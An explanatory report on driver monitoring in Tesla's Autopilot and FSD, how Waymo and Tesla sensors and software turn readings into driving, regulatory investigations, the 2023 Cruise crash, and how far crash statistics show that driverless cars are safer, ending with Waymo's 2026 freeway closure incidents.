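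The cheapest way to check on a driver is with a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. The car issues warnings if the sensor detects no torque for too long. The sensor may miss an alert driver's light touch, and a driver looking at a phone can avoid the warnings by resting a hand on the wheel. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, called torque "a poor surrogate for monitoring driving engagement", the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported.

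The warnings can also come too late. At the time of the Mountain View crash, Autopilot allowed up to three minutes without hands on the wheel in some motorway conditions. It detected no torque on the wheel for 43 per cent of the last minute before the crash and gave no warning in that minute. By 2020 Tesla had shortened the delay to 60 seconds at 25 miles per hour and 10 seconds at 90. European rules required a visual warning within 15 seconds and an audible one after 30. In Mountain View less than six seconds passed between Autopilot's wrong turn and the impact, so none of these schedules would have been quick enough if the driver had let go of the wheel only when the turn began.

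A camera can monitor where the driver is looking. Cadillac's 2018 CT6 had an infrared camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's head position. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerts operators when they look away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Such a system would probably have responded to the Tempe operator's longer glances at her phone, but it cannot detect whether someone who is facing the road is paying attention to it.

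Quicker warnings seem to help. The NTSB cites a 2015 NHTSA study in which drivers were more attentive when a prompt came after 2 seconds of inattention than after 7. Warnings that combined a visual signal with sound or vibration were also better than a single kind of signal at getting drivers to take control when the car unexpectedly changed lanes. These results come from trials of driver attention and do not show how many crashes monitoring prevents.

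In June 2022 NHTSA stepped up an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot (Krisher, 2022, *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious*). In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, because Autopilot's checks on drivers might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the update worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

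### Tesla's supervised system in late 2026

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, follows a route through city streets, changes lanes and parks. The driver must still watch the road, so it remains at Level 2.

NHTSA is investigating how FSD copes with poor visibility and whether it obeys traffic laws. The visibility investigation began in October 2024 after four crashes, and NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. This stage often comes before a recall and covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA found that FSD failed to warn drivers when sun glare or fog blinded its cameras. Without a warning, a driver may have no sign that the cameras have stopped working properly. NHTSA also found that Tesla might be under-reporting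 crashes in these conditions.

The investigation into traffic violations began in October 2025 and covered 2.88 million Tesla cars. A Xinhua article, reprinted in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), cited 58 reports of violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The investigation was still open in spring 2026, according to CBT News.

NHTSA has also opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into individual crashes involving Teslas with driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman.

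Establishing who was driving often requires data from the car. In July 2026 NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in a fatal crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on when another car crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*. Such records alone do not establish the cause of a crash, since a driver may override a system because it has just made a mistake, and a system may be on in a crash that no driver could have avoided.

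### Is supervised driving safer?

Tesla says that FSD is ten times safer than human drivers, and US senators have asked for proof (Carscoops, 2026). In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA that cites a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind Tesla's claims weak and misleading.

The figures deserve some weight because they cover a very large amount of real driving. Tesla also says it counts a crash against the system if it was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so a crash is still counted if the system switches off at the last moment. A person and a computer together could also plausibly avoid crashes that either would have had alone.

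The comparison is unreliable because people may use FSD on different roads from those in the national average and in newer cars with better emergency braking, and Tesla owners may differ from other drivers in age or income. Differences in roads alone can produce a large gap. Suppose that everyone, with or without FSD, crashes once per 2 million miles on motorways and once per 500,000 miles on city streets. If 90 per cent of FSD miles are on motorways, FSD users will crash about once per 1.5 million miles. If only 30 per cent of everyone else's miles are on motorways, they will crash about once per 650,000 miles. FSD would then look more than twice as safe even though it had prevented no crashes.

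These numbers are invented, and differences in roads may not explain a tenfold gap. A fairer test would compare the same models of Tesla on the same kinds of road, with FSD on and off. Drivers might still switch FSD off when conditions got difficult, so the hardest miles would be counted as miles without it. Even a perfect comparison would measure the system with a person ready to correct it, so it could not show how safe the car would be with nobody watching.

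## How a driverless car turns sensor data into driving

A driverless car has no person to catch its mistakes, so its sensors and software have to notice a hazard and respond in time. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, near a primary school at drop-off time. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child at the edge of the SUV and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the collision. Waymo reported minor injuries.

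A driverless car handles a moment like this in roughly these steps. Laser pulses that were bouncing off the SUV start coming back from something just beyond it. A few pixels change in the camera images, and the radar registers movement across the street. The software combines these readings into one object with a position, a size and a speed, and classifies it as a pedestrian. It calculates that the pedestrian is entering the car's lane and predicts where they will be over the next few seconds. It then compares possible paths, such as carrying on, steering round the pedestrian or stopping, and sends a command to the brakes.

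By then new readings have arrived and the cycle has begun again. Tesla's cars issue a new command 36 times a second, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a 2026 talk by the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy. At that rate, a car travelling at 17 miles per hour moves about 20 centimetres between commands.

### What each sensor can detect

The newest Waymo cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones, according to Waymo (2024). The sensors' fields of view overlap all round the car and reach up to 500 metres.

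| Sensor | What it measures | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour and brightness, in fine detail | Darkness, glare, low contrast, dirt or water on the lens |
| Lidar | Distance and shape | Heavy rain, fog, snow and road spray; highly reflective signs can distort its picture |
| Radar | Distance and speed | Fine detail, so two objects close together may look like one |
| Microphone | Sounds such as sirens, and their direction | Wind noise at speed, and anything silent |

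Only the cameras can capture the text on a road sign or the colour of a traffic light. But a camera image is flat, so the software has to infer distance from clues such as an object's apparent size. Lidar measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses. If a pulse returns after 200 billionths of a second, it has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Lidar also supplies its own light, so it works as well at night as in daylight.

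Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog and rain much better than light does. Waves that bounce off an approaching object come back at a slightly higher frequency, so radar can measure the object's speed from a single reading. The car's microphones often pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

This sensor set belongs to Waymo's sixth generation of hardware, which began driverless operation in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The fifth generation, which includes the car in Santa Monica, has 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Electrek. Waymo could use fewer cameras in the sixth generation because the new ones have a resolution of 17 megapixels. The new hardware also has systems that clean the sensors.

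No sensor on either generation can reliably detect a child through an SUV. Adding more sensors to the same car would not have solved that problem.

### Combining the readings

Suppose a radar measures the distance to the car ahead as 50 metres and a camera measures it as 54. Both readings contain random errors. Engineers describe the typical size of these errors by the standard deviation, which here is 1 metre for the radar and 3 metres for the camera. A plain average of 52 metres would give the camera's reading too much weight.

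A standard method of sensor fusion weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The radar gets a weight of 1/1² = 1 and the camera a weight of 1/3² = 1/9. The combined estimate is

(1 × 50 + 1/9 × 54) / (1 + 1/9) = 50.4 metres.

The combined estimate has a variance of 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, so its standard deviation is about 0.95 metres. This is slightly more precise than the radar alone, even though the camera's standard deviation is three times the radar's.

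This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. Suppose the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, and a timing fault makes the software treat both readings as current when they are a tenth of a second old. Both readings are then 2 metres too long, and so is the combined estimate. The calculated standard deviation is still 0.95 metres, so nothing in the result indicates a fault.

Errors that are only partly shared also make the weighted average less accurate. Correlation measures how closely two errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that rise and fall in step. With a correlation of 0.5, the same weighted average has a standard deviation of about 1.08 metres, which is worse than using the radar alone. This is why adding a radar helps much more against glare than adding a second camera facing the same way.

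The software also has to make sure that the readings come from the same object. If the camera had given 80 metres, the formula would have produced 53 metres, where there might be nothing.

Waymo now uses a trained neural network instead of a fixed formula to combine data from its sensors. The software matches each lidar measurement to the corresponding pixels in the camera image, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. Such a network can learn to rely less on cameras in the dark, but it cannot recover information that every sensor missed.

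### Position, prediction and planning

Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, enough to place a car in the wrong lane. Waymo's cars get a more precise position by matching live sensor readings to detailed maps, according to Automotive Dive. If the map shows a lamp post 12 metres ahead of the car's estimated position but the lidar measures 11.6 metres, the car is probably 40 centimetres further forward than estimated. Repeating the comparison with many posts, kerbs and walls corrects the position in every direction.

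The map also contains the layout of lanes and junctions, which helps when the sensors have a poor view. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input, which lets the computer focus on whatever is new, such as a detour. Tesla's system uses ordinary navigation directions instead of detailed maps. Tesla therefore has no detailed maps to keep up to date, but its software must work out the layout of each junction from the camera images.

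Next, the software predicts what other road users will do. In Waymo's public collection of driving data for this task, a program receives one second of movement and must predict the next eight. Two of the programs used for comparison in *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) generate 192 possible paths, group similar ones and keep six, each with a probability. A pedestrian at the kerb might wait, cross or turn back, and a single best guess could leave out the dangerous possibility. Prediction also depends on an object's history, so Uber's software failed in Tempe when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's past positions.

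The planning software uses these predictions to choose a path, taking account of collision risk, traffic law and comfort. By Horvitz's rule, even a small chance that someone will step off the kerb justifies slowing down, because a needless slowdown does so little harm.

In Santa Monica, Waymo used a computer model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, compared with 6 for its car. If both braked at 8 metres per second squared, a typical figure for hard braking, the car would have achieved the lower speed by braking about a quarter of a second sooner. That is a real advantage for the computer, though both the model and the comparison are Waymo's.

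The comparison also starts when the child appears. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough before then, given the school, the other children and the double-parked vehicles (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Steady braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, which here was at least 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car doing 15 miles per hour that braked just as hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the child. A planner therefore has to allow for people it cannot yet detect by treating the space behind a parked SUV as somewhere a child might come from.

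### From separate programs to large learned models

In its early days, Waymo used many specialised programs, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for recognising green lights. Engineers could test each program separately, but each passed on only the information its designers had planned for. For example, a program may label an object "pedestrian" without passing on the fact that the person is looking at a phone.

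Elluswamy illustrates the problem with chickens at the side of a road. The car should wait if the birds are about to cross, and the best clue is how their legs are moving. Under the old approach, someone would have to build a detector for chicken legs. Tesla instead trains a single network that takes in video from eight cameras, sound, the car's speed and navigation directions, and produces steering and acceleration. Engineers call this an end-to-end system.

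Waymo's researchers explored a similar idea in EMMA, a research model built on Gemini, Google's AI model for text and images. EMMA took in camera images and a written prompt containing the car's recent positions and an instruction such as "go straight". It output the car's future positions, also as text. In one example, the output listed 25 points covering the next five seconds, from 0.83 to 31.83 metres ahead of the car.

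Nobody had to label the training examples for the basic version, because the recordings already showed where the car went next. For another version, the researchers first trained the same model on a much larger set of 24 million driving scenarios. They also had the model describe the important objects nearby and choose a general action, such as braking, before it wrote out a path, which improved its planning by 6.7 per cent. Describing the weather and the road made no difference to the driving.

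With both improvements, EMMA's predicted positions over five seconds differed from the recorded ones by an average of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.63 metres for the better of two established programs. Those programs had the advantage of lidar-based inputs, so the result was good evidence for learning from images. But the test only compared EMMA's paths with recorded drives, so it could not show what would happen if EMMA made a small error and had to drive on from there.

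EMMA handled no more than four images from each camera at a time and could not use lidar or radar. A version the researchers adapted for speed updated three times a second, so a car going 17 miles per hour would travel 2.5 metres between updates. The researchers also could not guarantee that the model's written reasons would match the path it chose.

Waymo's current system keeps a model of this kind but no longer depends on it for quick reactions. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes three connected parts. A sensor fusion network quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, handles unusual situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the fusion network may detect enough room to pass, while the vision-language model signals that the car should turn round or take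 another route. A third network, the world decoder, uses the output of both to predict how other road users will move and to propose a path.

Waymo trains large versions of these networks, called teachers, which are too slow to run in a car. It then trains smaller student networks to reproduce the teachers' results. Before the car follows a proposed path, a separate safety system checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws. This check can reject a path that leads into a detected cyclist, but if it uses the same sensor data, it cannot protect a cyclist the sensors missed.

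Waymo argues that a single network that turns camera images into steering is too hard to inspect. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Elluswamy replies that engineers can attach probes to Tesla's network. For example, they can have it reconstruct the surrounding scene in three dimensions and check whether it has located objects correctly.

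The two designs are more alike than the companies' arguments suggest. Understanding AI points out that Waymo also trains its three parts together. When the decoder makes a poor choice in training, the correction passes back through the other two networks, which learn to supply more useful information. Waymo gets much of the benefit of end-to-end training while keeping intermediate results that engineers can check, such as a list of detected objects.

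### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar?

Tesla's driverless taxis use cameras but not lidar or radar. Waymo and most Chinese operators combine all three. Caixin's *特斯拉无人驾驶出租车投入小批量运营 技术路线之争再起* (2026) reported that the dispute over which sensors to use intensified again when Tesla put its Cybercab into service.

Tesla's best argument is that people drive using their eyes. Elluswamy says that camera images already contain enough information and that the hard part is extracting it. He says the teams in the DARPA races relied on other sensors because the AI of the time could not interpret images. That fits Stanley, whose software needed examples from lidar to recognise drivable ground in a camera image. Image recognition has improved greatly since then.

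Cameras are also cheap. Contrary Research's *Tesla, Waymo, and the Great Sensor Debate* reports that a single lidar cost about $75,000 in the early 2010s and cites an estimate of $12,700 for all the sensors on a fifth-generation Waymo in 2024. Because cameras cost so little, Tesla can put the same ones on every car it sells and collect data from all of them. Additional sensors can also introduce errors, as when delayed lidar data made Stanley swerve to avoid obstacles that did not exist.

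Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts the comparison between cameras and human eyes. In a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), he said cameras alone were a reasonable choice for roughly matching a human driver or building a driver-assistance product. He objects to relying on them in cars that must be far safer than people. He argued that each further step in reliability, such as from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes about ten times the effort of the one before. A camera-only system may improve quickly at first and then level off before it is safe enough.

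He showed examples from Waymo's cars. In a Phoenix dust storm, the camera image was almost blank while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. Another car caught a tree branch that its wipers could not remove, and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

These examples show that lidar and radar can provide information that cameras miss, but a company chooses which examples to show. Thirumalai reported more systematic evidence that visibility was much worse when Waymo left out one or more types of sensor while training its models. This supports Waymo's choice to use three types of sensor, although a system designed around all three could be expected to perform worse without one.

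Some of the evidence against relying on cameras comes from Tesla. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Tesla's supervised driving system, FSD, which stopped using radar when the company began moving to cameras alone in 2021. Tesla's responses to NHTSA showed that FSD had failed to warn drivers, and that in crashes in poor visibility it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested that an updated warning system might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified.

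In July 2026 NHTSA demanded records connected with an internal Tesla document whose title means roughly "radar saves us", according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). The article also reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, once wrote privately that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no available radar was good enough.

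Darkness has also limited Tesla's driverless service. In October 2026 the company extended its closing time in Austin, Texas, from 10 pm to 11 pm. In *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, Lambert (2026) reports Musk as saying that the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lidar would help because it detects an animal by its shape and distance, whatever its colour. Tesla has instead restricted the operational design domain, which is a legitimate way to manage a weak sensor but leaves passengers without a ride after 11 pm.

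Tesla's taxis now carry passengers without a driver, which shows that cameras can be enough for some driverless trips. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. But the 380,000 driverless miles Tesla had confirmed by August, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo, are too few to show how often rare failures happen.

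The evidence favours Waymo on driving in darkness, dust and glare, but it is much less clear that lidar is necessary on a well-lit street in good weather. The two companies' crash rates cannot settle this, because their cars also differ in maps, software and where they operate. A fair test would compare equally well-trained systems on the same roads, with and without the additional sensors.

The cost argument against lidar is also weakening. The price of lidar has fallen as carmakers have begun fitting it to ordinary cars. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo vehicle may soon cost about $60,000, and it estimates Tesla's remaining cost advantage at around $20,000 per car.

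### Learning from the fleet and from simulation

Tesla's strongest advantage is the number of cars it can learn from. Elluswamy estimates that the fleet could produce 500 years of driving data every day. Most of this driving is uneventful, so Tesla selects recordings of less common things, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing the road.

The network needs those examples because it can easily learn to link an action to the wrong cause. Elluswamy puts 30 seconds of input at about two billion pieces of data, from which the network must produce two outputs, steering and speed. Among so many inputs, some will coincide with braking by chance. If most recordings of braking for a fire engine were made at night, a network might connect the braking with darkness. Recordings from many places and times of day help the network avoid such false connections.

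Waymo has fewer cars but learns from the trips they make without a human driver. A program called the Critic searches recordings of these trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates examples of what the car should have done, retrains the driving software on them and tests it in simulation before release. Engineers concentrate on the hardest cases.

The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they can share errors, much as sensors can. If that model has learned to treat a dangerous manoeuvre as normal, the car might perform it, the simulator might show no bad result and the Critic might not flag it. Waymo also relies on human judgement, safety reviews and rider feedback, which can catch mistakes that all three programs miss.

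Simulation lets engineers test situations that are too rare or dangerous to arrange on a road. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the driver behind carries on as before and may appear to drive through it. In a closed-loop simulation, the car and other road users react to each other.

Both companies now use neural networks to generate such worlds. Waymo (2026) introduced one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo's network creates matching camera and lidar data. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge number of videos, the network can depict things Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also rerun a real trip with the car taking a different path, or convert a dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have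 recorded.

Tesla's simulator generates video for all eight of the car's cameras. Engineers used it to recreate a scene in which the car had driven too close to a pedestrian walking a dog. With the new software, the simulated car kept its distance. The recreated scene was missing a stop sign, which Elluswamy rightly said was unimportant for that test. The same error would ruin a test of whether the car stops at junctions, so engineers need to know what a simulator gets wrong as well as how realistic it looks.

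### Why a closed road is still difficult

A temporary road closure, routine for a human driver, combines several difficulties for a driverless car. The map may show an open lane, and the lidar may detect nothing solid beyond a gap between two cones. The car may have to recognize the closure from a sign, a row of cones and a worker waving traffic to the other side, and it may have to cross a line it should normally stay behind.

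Each closure is also different. Suppose a particular arrangement of cones, signs and workers occurs once every 10 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet it about 20 times a year, perhaps in a different place and light each time. That leaves few examples for training the network and even fewer for testing it.

Vision-language models should help because they have learned about signs, cones and police officers from far more than driving data. Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA to recognize blocked roads by giving it camera images and asking, "is the road ahead temporarily blocked?" Elluswamy showed an example in which Tesla's network generated an explanation that a detour sign meant it should turn left. But generating a long explanation takes too much time in a moving car. Tesla therefore uses such reasoning during training, so that the driving network learns to make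 the right choice without writing out the reasons. Waymo runs its vision-language model in the car, where it supplies hints while faster networks control the steering and brakes.

Neither method guarantees that the car will respond correctly to a closure unlike those in the training data. Generated scenes can add variety, but engineers have to know which kinds of closure to ask for. Waymo argues that test drives with a person at the wheel can also hide gaps in the software's abilities, because the person may deal with a strange situation before anyone notices that the software could not.

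## The record of cars with no driver, 2020 to 2026

In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. The service expanded slowly and covered five cities in late 2025, according to CBS News. That November Waymo began taking paying passengers on freeways. Employees and guests had already ridden on them for more than a year, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, and the new routes cut journey times by up to half.

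Growth then sped up, and by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. It had 4,488 driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) and served 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began removing those employees in January 2026. By August, it had confirmed fewer driverless miles than Waymo's fleet drives in a day. In China, the internet company Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in a single week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo had been giving each week that spring. Pony.ai, a smaller Chinese operator, had more than 1,100 cars at the end of 2025.

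Most of the evidence on safety comes from Waymo. Its cars have driven much further without a driver than Tesla's have. US rules require Waymo to report crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate.

### The Cruise crash

In 2023 Waymo's main rival in San Francisco was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching nearly 8 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

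Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after a side impact. The sensors had briefly detected the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. A human driver would almost certainly have known that someone was under the car.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next day, when they met regulators. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the employees planned to rely on the full video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had seen footage only up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise's written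 reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. A paper from the California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a driver.

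A better collision detector could have prevented the dragging, but not the concealment. Regulators could not judge the crash until they had all the footage. Public statistics on driverless cars also depend on what companies report.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). Waymo puts the reduction at 93 per cent for crashes that injured pedestrians.

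It is hard to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed under the same conditions. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues described their method in a 2025 paper covering the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They took police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, kept only those involving ordinary passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used, and divided the number of crashes by the miles people drove there.

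Crashes are more common in a busy city centre than in a quiet suburb, and Waymo's cars spend a lot of time in city centres. The researchers therefore divided each area into small cells and gave most weight to the cells where Waymo drove most. They also raised the injury-crash figure for human drivers, because NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of these crashes are never reported to the police. For Waymo's crashes, they used the reports the company must file with NHTSA. They counted every crash, whoever caused it.

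Several of these choices could bias the result. The correction for unreported crashes raises the human crash rate, and it is only an estimate. If police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the correction multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without it, Waymo's rate would be 26 per cent of the human rate instead of 18 per cent, a reduction of 74 per cent instead of 82.

Weather may also make Waymo's cars look safer than human drivers. The company keeps its cars off some fast roads when flooding is likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), while many people drive anyway. Waymo's figures would also look better if its total included freeway miles and the human benchmark did not, just as easier roads can improve Tesla's figures.

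The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. It is the right comparison for judging whether a city becomes safer when Waymo rides replace average driving, but it does not show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. On the other hand, Waymo's count includes crashes in which somebody ran into its car while it was waiting at a red light, which better driving by Waymo could not have prevented.

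None of these problems seems big enough to explain the whole difference. The true human rate would have to be less than a fifth of the benchmark for Waymo to be no safer than human drivers. The exact percentages are less certain than the conclusion that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people than average drivers would have.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by a system that may differ from the one on the road today.

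The changes to Waymo's software do not seem to have made its average record worse. Over the first 56.7 million miles, which ended in January 2025, Kusano and colleagues found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The reduction is 95 per cent over the whole 270 million miles, nearly four-fifths of which came later.

A large fleet can also test a new version quickly. Suppose that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and that Waymo's rate is 82 per cent lower, at 0.72. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have about 14 injury crashes in five weeks. If a new version doubled the rate, the increase to about 29 would probably be noticeable. But Reimer is right about rarer faults. A new version could handle ordinary streets as well as the last one and still do something dangerous near a stopped school bus, and the injury count might not change for months.

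### Why deaths are harder to judge

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves on deaths. They took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had exactly that rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ.

This chance shrinks as the distance grows. Once it falls to 5 per cent, a record with no deaths gives 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. The expression equals 0.05 when *n* is about 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles.

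Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. Waymo covered nearly the same distance in less than six years, mostly with paying customers. But the calculation applies only to a record with no deaths, and at least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars by the autumn of 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit him.

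Neither death suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but both belong in the comparison because the national rate of 1.09 also includes blameless drivers. Counting them in full is not quite fair, though, because the national rate counts a death in a six-car crash only once, rather than once for each car. By the same method, a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to reach 95 per cent confidence, and a fleet with two would need about 578 million.

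Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes much longer because it requires data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 42 years at 4 million miles a week. A safer fleet would need even longer. Waymo therefore relies on serious injuries, which are more common.

The national rate also covers country roads and freeways, while most of Waymo's miles have been on city streets. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Yeshiva University, says freeways are simpler in some ways because they have no pedestrians, cyclists or cross traffic. But mistakes there are more dangerous. "It's very easy to kill someone at 65 miles per hour," he said, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*. A good record on city streets is therefore weak evidence about deaths on freeways, where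 Waymo's cars had problems in 2026.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's recall filings, which NHTSA publishes, give the best account of the first half of the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events of April and May. The main sources for November are the DMV's statement, quoted at length in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and a second recall filing, quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

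| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day and pauses its freeway rides. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software and recalls 3,871 cars. |
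| Late July | Freeway rides return gradually. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed off with cones. |
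| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes. |

Some dates are uncertain. According to the June recall filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. The press did not report that rides had resumed until a month later, perhaps because the cars drove without passengers at first. Sataua and Potter both date the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which would fit 9 November better.

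In May, one passenger wrote that the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it (SFist, 2026). Waymo gave two possible causes for the incidents that month. Either the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or it had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is plausible because stopping in a fast lane can lead to a crash from behind. Planning software that weighs that danger too heavily may drive through a gap between two cones rather than stop.

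The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them priority over other hazards. It also slowed a car that detected it might be in one. Waymo added better information about planned roadworks and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a closure.

Even after the further update on 6 November, three more cars drove into closed lanes within days. In the Interstate 280 incident, the car briefly drove on the hard shoulder to try to pass the patrol cars, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. The DMV concluded that Waymo's freeway driving was "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

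The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to test there with specialists behind the wheel. The new recall covers all 4,488 of its cars. Waymo still had no final fix on 30 November, and for now it is keeping driverless cars off freeways.

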